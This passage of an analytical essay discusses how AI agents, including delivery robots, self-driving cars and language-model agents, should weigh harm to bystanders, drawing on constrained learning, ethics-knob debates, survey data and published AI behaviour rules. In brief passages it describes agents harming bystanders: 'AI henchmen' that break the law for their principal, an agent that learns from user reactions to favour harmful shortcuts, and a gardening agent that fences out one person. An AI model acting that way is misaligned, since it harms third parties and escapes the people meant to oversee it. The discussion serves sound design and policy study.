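where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out unexpectedly, $T$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ is a lower limit on the share of recordings that match both requests. If that share falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the bound grows more than eightyfold. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound, but the reason for concern is clear. If few recorded couriers were both fast and harmless, a firm that requests both is asking for what the agent has seen least. Bai and colleagues reduce the problem by giving safe, successful recordings extra influence in training and by penalising harm.

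For language models, the evidence depends on who judges the answers. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the program chose a $\lambda$ of 0.6 for a Llama model. Lower values broke the limit on harm, and higher ones sacrificed more helpfulness than necessary. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the selected answers, its ratings were nearly the same at 0, 0.6 and 2. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness tended to rise and fall together. Alternatively, $\lambda$ may change the specialised scorers' numbers more than it changes anything a reader would notice.

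Engineers can also adjust a model's internal signals while it runs, a technique called activation steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, including steering, prompting and retraining, for making two small models express chosen concepts. Stronger steering generally did more damage to the models' other abilities, and any steering method that had a larger effect than a well-written prompt also did more damage. When the smaller model was prompted in four other languages, most methods still produced the concept about as strongly, but answers were less relevant than in English for 11 of the 13 methods compared. None of the concepts was concern for bystanders, so these results only suggest that a strong setting for it might damage an agent's other abilities.

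### Agents that must keep count of harm

With a fixed coefficient, harm the robot has already done doesn't affect its next choice, because that harm lowers the score of every remaining option equally. But a robot with a limit on each trip's harm has to keep a running total. It then observes both its surroundings and the total of its past rewards, a combination researchers call an *augmented state*.

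*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) points out that an agent that relies on a running total of its rewards needs reward signals after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. Earlier researchers had overlooked this. An ordinary robot can learn to fold clothes in a laboratory where motion-capture sensors measure its success, then work in a home without them. A robot that relies on a running total can't follow its policy without those sensors, even though it can still observe its surroundings.

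Vamplew and Foale show how replacing the reward signal with a program that predicts the rewards can go wrong. Suppose an agent serves two people, and its score is the smaller of their two totals. Its first action gives 4 units to one of them at random, and its second gives 4 units to whichever person it picks. If the agent can see who received the first 4, both people end up with 4. If it can't, it picks the wrong person half the time, and its score averages 2. The predictor doesn't help, because it gives only the average result of the first action, 2 units each. A different first action would lead to 3 units for each person, which is the best plan for an agent that can't see the rewards. But an agent trained with the rewards visible would have learned to avoid this action, because the other plan gave each person 4. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise trainers who expect to lose the reward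 signal to use the predictor during training as well.

A deployed robot can easily miss harm to bystanders. A simulator records every pedestrian's delay, but a robot in a real market doesn't detect a woman twisting her ankle after it has passed. If a robot with a limit of 3 minutes of delay per trip detects only half the delay it causes, it can cause 6 minutes before it reacts.

Some agents don't need the running total, for example if their surroundings are fully predictable or all their rewards come at the end. Neither is true in a market, so a robot there has to keep count of harm under per-trip limits and other non-linear rules. With the plain coefficient it only has to forecast harm, which is a practical advantage.

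### Is it worth waiting?

The best reason to leave the weight until deployment is that people can then see what they are choosing. A town council may have no opinion about a coefficient of 0.4, but it can decide whether saving a customer 2 minutes is worth 5 minutes of pedestrians' time. Keeping the task and harm scores separate also makes accidents easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. If it has one combined score, it can report only that swerving would have lowered that score by 3.451, whereas with separate scores it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. But a firm can also get these clearer explanations by fixing the weight in advance and recording the two scores separately.

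Local knowledge is a weaker reason to wait until deployment than it seems. In a town where the detour saves the customer only 2 minutes, a robot with a coefficient of 1 already switches to the shortcut, because it compares the routes available there, so different streets don't require a different weight. Local people can add more by noticing harms that the score misses. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traffic system that treats all pollution alike until someone notices that it is high around a school. They suggest scoring pollution near schools separately.

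A weight that can be adjusted at deployment is most useful when the required weight changes. If a regulator doubled the required weight, a firm could comply the same day instead of retraining its agents.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Somebody still has to choose, and it may be a manager who gains from faster deliveries. This person sees figures from training, where the detour did 1 minute of harm. If a school has since opened on that street and the detour now does 5 minutes of harm, the shortcut is better at a coefficient of 1, but the person choosing can't tell that from the dial.

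Letting the agent adjust itself may make matters worse. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose that an agent watch its user's reactions and switch policies when the user seems displeased. They accept that the agent must misbehave before it can correct itself, and that it may then need to repair the damage. The method also misses harm to bystanders that the user doesn't see. The customer sees that the parcel arrived early but never sees the shoppers, so a robot that learned from the customer's reactions would come to favour going through the market.

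Finally, if the weight can be set to zero, the robot needs a policy that does its task well while ignoring harm to bystanders. A typing error, an impatient manager or an intruder could select that policy, whereas someone would have to retrain a robot with one fixed policy to make it behave that way. If the firm uses a library of policies, it can delete the careless one and ship the rest. With a single adjustable policy, it can train only on weights above 0.4, but then nobody knows what the robot will do if someone enters 0.1. An output filter offers even less protection, because setting $\lambda$ to zero switches off the penalty. A firm that wants an adjustable weight is therefore safer with a library, even if it costs more to train.

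## May deployers and users change how much an agent cares about third parties?

If the weight a robot gives to bystanders' safety can change after training, somebody has to decide who may change it. The fullest debate about this concerns self-driving cars, whose passengers might choose a setting that would sacrifice them to save bystanders.

### A knob in the car

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a car whose passenger decides in advance how it should behave when a fatal crash is unavoidable. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people, in egoistic mode it does the reverse, and in impartial mode it minimises deaths.

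The paper also describes a continuous dial, because the outcomes of real crashes are uncertain. The dial's position $x$ is the weight on the passenger's life, and $1-x$ is the weight on a third party's life. The caring coefficient is therefore $w = (1-x)/x$. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and picks the option with the lower result.

| Dial $x$ | Coefficient $w$ | Swerving kills passenger | Going straight kills third party | Weighted risks | Car's choice |
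|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 50% | 90% | 0.30, 0.36 | swerve |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 50% | 70% | 0.30, 0.28 | go straight |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 0.095, 0.05 | go straight |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2% | 100% | 0.02, 0.01 | go straight |

An impartial car would swerve every time.

Contissa and colleagues give a legal reason for letting passengers make this choice. A driver who kills others to save his own life can often plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice is in no danger, and Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would excuse programming a car to kill several pedestrians instead of one passenger. If the passenger sets the knob, the defence may apply again, though he might still owe compensation and would probably pay more for insurance. They doubt the law would accept the choices in the last two rows. If a manufacturer builds a knob that allows an illegal choice,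 Contissa and colleagues would hold both the manufacturer and the passenger liable.

Under this argument, a delivery customer has no right to a knob, because a late parcel doesn't threaten her life. Contissa and colleagues reach a similar result for a car that must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by while its passenger is safe. In that case, the knob has no effect and the car should minimise deaths.

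### Why everyone might choose the selfish setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would make travel more dangerous for everyone. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their example, in which two people share a car, a third travels alone, and only one car can escape a crash. Chance determines which car gets to choose. One person dies if every car minimises deaths, but an average of 1.5 people die if every car protects its own passengers, because one or two deaths are equally likely.

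We can extend the example to work out one traveller's risk of death before she knows which seat she will have:

| Her setting | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 2/6 | 4/6 |
| Protect herself | 1/6 | 3/6 |

Her setting matters only when she is alone and her car chooses, which happens one time in six. Protecting herself lowers her risk by 1/6 whatever the others do, but it adds 2/6 to the other two travellers' combined risk. If all three protect themselves, each person's risk is 3/6 instead of 2/6. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one at the loading bay, with the same threshold. A traveller whose caring coefficient is above 0.5 would choose to minimise deaths without compulsion.

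Gogoll and Müller conclude that governments should use an industry standard to require the same ethics setting in all cars. The setting's maxim, as Bracanović quotes it in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, is "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

Their argument works because travellers change roles. Someone who rides alone today may share a car tomorrow, so a rule that puts her at a disadvantage on one trip protects her on another. A pedestrian who never rides in a car never takes a turn bearing that disadvantage, and Gogoll and Müller leave open whether pedestrians count among the people affected. Passengers who never walk gain nothing from a rule that protects her, so the case for it has to rest on her rights or on impartiality.

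Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. Nobody can presume that a pedestrian would agree to die so that a passenger can live, and under a mandatory setting the state would sacrifice people who never agreed to it. A German government ethics commission similarly concluded in 2017 that sacrificing one person to save several is impermissible. Bracanović would therefore give cars no rule for choosing between lives.

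That might work in rare emergencies, but ordinary driving also requires weighing smaller risks. How fast a car passes a school and how much room it leaves a cyclist both trade the passenger's time against other people's safety.

### Cars that people praise but won't buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in the United States. Respondents broadly supported, on moral grounds, cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but had little desire to own one. The purchase figures below are median answers on a scale up to 100.

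| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Should a car sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians? | 76% approve |
| Should it do so to save one pedestrian? | 23% approve |
| How likely are you to buy a car that protects you and a relative at all costs? | 50 |
| How likely are you to buy one that would sacrifice you both to minimise deaths? | 19 |
| How likely are you to buy a car if the government doesn't regulate this choice? | 59 |
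| How likely are you to buy one if the government requires it to minimise deaths? | 21 |

The approval figures imply rough caring coefficients. Sacrificing one passenger to save $n$ pedestrians is worthwhile when $w$ exceeds $1/n$, so a respondent who approves of the sacrifice to save ten pedestrians has a $w$ of at least 0.1, and one who approves of it to save a single pedestrian has a $w$ of at least 1. About half of the respondents seem to fall between those values, wanting pedestrians to count, but for less than passengers.

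Bonnefon and colleagues warn that making a setting mandatory could increase deaths if it delayed the switch to safer, self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year and self-driving cars would prevent 90 of them if everyone switched. If a mandatory setting prevented two of the remaining ten deaths, it would save lives overall only if it deterred fewer than about 2% of drivers from switching.

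The surveys don't show that so many people would stay away. They date from 2015, before anyone could hail a driverless taxi, and Bonnefon and colleagues thought attitudes might change. The objection is even weaker for parcel delivery. A customer whose robot has to take the detour waits two extra minutes, so few people are likely to give up deliveries over it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

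OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, divides up the authority to change that behaviour. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision of 29 October 2026, which organises the rules around five values. They include faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, and care, which involves attending to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects.

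These rules resemble constraints more than a caring coefficient. In an earlier edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey developers and users unless an instruction fell into specific categories that required a refusal or a safer answer. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the "red line" principles had not changed.

Mowshowitz found one change that matters to bystanders. OpenAI moved its principle about controlling side effects from root level, which only OpenAI can alter, to user level, which a user can explicitly override. He regrets this, though he relays a Claude model's comment that users could already override the principle in practice.

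Letting users change how much an agent cares about side effects makes sense when those effects fall on the users themselves. Someone who owns a folder may tell an agent not to worry about what it deletes there. If the folder also holds a colleague's work, the user shouldn't be able to waive the colleague's protection, so that protection has to come from other principles, such as harm minimisation.

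OpenAI also says a model shouldn't evade a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work to another agent. It also says the model should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.

A model should avoid hurting strangers, but helping them carries much less weight. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, which its models should not pursue autonomously.

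Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. Operators, the firms that build products on Claude, may adjust its default behaviour within Anthropic's limits and decide how much their users may adjust. No one may lift the few hard constraints, such as the ban on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Otherwise, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh benefits against harms, including harms to people outside the conversation. Relevant factors include how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it affects, whether Claude would cause it directly and whether the person at risk consented. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect others. It also asks Claude to take more responsibility for harm it causes than for harm it could prevent.

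Many changes operators can make under such rules affect the estimate of harm, not the weight the model gives it. If a hospital tells a model that its users are nurses, a question about lethal doses becomes less likely to lead to a poisoning. The model can answer more freely while caring about the potential victim as much as before. An instruction to ignore the victim is different because it contains no information about her risk.

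Neither company publishes a number for the weight, and written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### What a contract can't change

Suppose the delivery firm's terms of service let customers choose "express mode", which lowers the robot's coefficient to 0.1. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so a shopper who breaks her wrist can still sue. The terms may settle whether the firm or the customer pays her. Offering express mode may itself be negligent if a reasonable firm would have kept the higher coefficient.

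However, lawsuits come after the injury, and nobody sues over a harm as small as a lost half-minute. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that designers build agents to refuse unlawful orders. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would break the law for a principal whenever they could get away with it. Human employees sometimes refuse such orders out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent may have neither. They also propose that the law give AI agents duties but not rights.

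A refusal of this kind would stop a principal from ordering an assault or a fraud, whatever the caring coefficient. It wouldn't settle which street the delivery robot takes, since driving slowly through a market may be legal. Negligence law also has no list of forbidden acts that an agent could check. To obey it, an agent would have to weigh precautions against harm, so it would still need something like a coefficient.

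### Four rules and three hard cases

Lawmakers could let whoever pays for the agent decide how much weight it gives to harm to third parties, fix one weight for everyone, set a minimum that deployers and users may exceed, or let each sector's regulator choose.

| Rule | Emergency vehicle | Competitive negotiation | User more caring than the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | can hurry, but so can a shoe delivery | bargains, perhaps unfairly | depends on the contract |
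| Fixed weight | can hurry if the patient's needs count | fails if the other side counts fully | user can't raise it |
| Floor | same as fixed weight | same as fixed weight | user can raise it |
| Sector regulator | regulator decides who may hurry | regulator defines fair dealing | depends on the regulator |

Under free choice, competition would tend to lower the weight given to bystanders, a problem that none of the three cases shows. Contissa and colleagues expect manufacturers who choose the setting to favour passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent. Delivery customers likewise choose between firms on speed. The people endangered, such as shoppers in the market, buy nothing from these firms, so they would have no way to push back.

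An emergency vehicle can give bystanders the usual weight, because its patient's greater need already raises the value of its task. Suppose a robot is carrying a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest, and each minute it saves is worth 100 ordinary minutes. With a coefficient of 1, the shortcut scores 1,000 − 6 = 994 and the detour scores 800 − 1 = 799. The robot takes the shortcut at any coefficient below 40. American states take a similar approach when they let ambulance drivers pass red lights but still require them to have due regard for everyone's safety.

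By the same arithmetic, the firm can get around a fixed weight or a floor. If it declares that every customer's minute is worth 100 ordinary minutes, it can keep its coefficient at 1 and still send shoes through the market as urgently as defibrillators. A floor therefore also needs a rule about units, and someone outside the firm has to decide which deliveries count as emergencies.

In a negotiation, the difficulty is deciding who counts as a bystander. Suppose an agent buys a used van that is worth $v$ to its customer and $c$ to the seller. At price $p$, an agent that gives the seller's gain a weight of $w$ maximises

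$$
(v-p) + w\,(p-c).
$$

When $w < 1$, the agent seeks the lowest price the seller will accept. At $w = 1$ it doesn't care about the price, and above 1 it tries to pay as much as possible, which makes it useless to the customer. The seller agreed to bargain and can walk away, so a lower price doesn't harm him as a bystander. Lies and threats do count as harm, because he didn't agree to those. Anthropic's constitution similarly asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. People outside the deal, such as a neighbour who would breathe the van's fumes, remain bystanders and keep their full weight.

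The third case tests who may raise a floor. Suppose the detour is closed. At the firm's coefficient of 1, the robot would drive through the market, but a customer asks for a coefficient of 2, at which the robot abandons the delivery and she has to fetch the parcel herself. The firm loses a sale, but it would also have lost one if she had cancelled the order, so it has little reason to complain. Under OpenAI's order of authority, though, the developer's instructions limit the user's, so the robot would take the extra care only if the firm's instructions allowed it.

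Her claim is weaker if she wants the robot to spend an hour helping strangers across the road, because the firm and the next customers would lose that hour of the robot's time. Users could reasonably have the right to raise the weight on harm if they bear the loss themselves, but need the firm's consent to raise the weight on help.

Raising the weight on harm to bystanders can also hurt people, as it did when the gardening agent fenced Bob out to protect Alice's flowers. A user could ask a robot to protect her sister's market stall, and the robot might block the aisle to keep other shoppers away. Setting a minimum weight for every bystander doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because Bob was fenced out even though his weight never fell. Users should therefore be free to make the agent's own conduct more careful, but not to have it restrain one bystander for another's benefit.

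A sector regulator could write these exceptions and decide how to value an emergency. It would struggle to set the whole weight, since one language-model agent may work in several sectors, dispatching a courier and negotiating a lease on the same day. A general floor on harm handles the three cases best if regulators define its units and exceptions. Lawmakers would still have to choose the floor.
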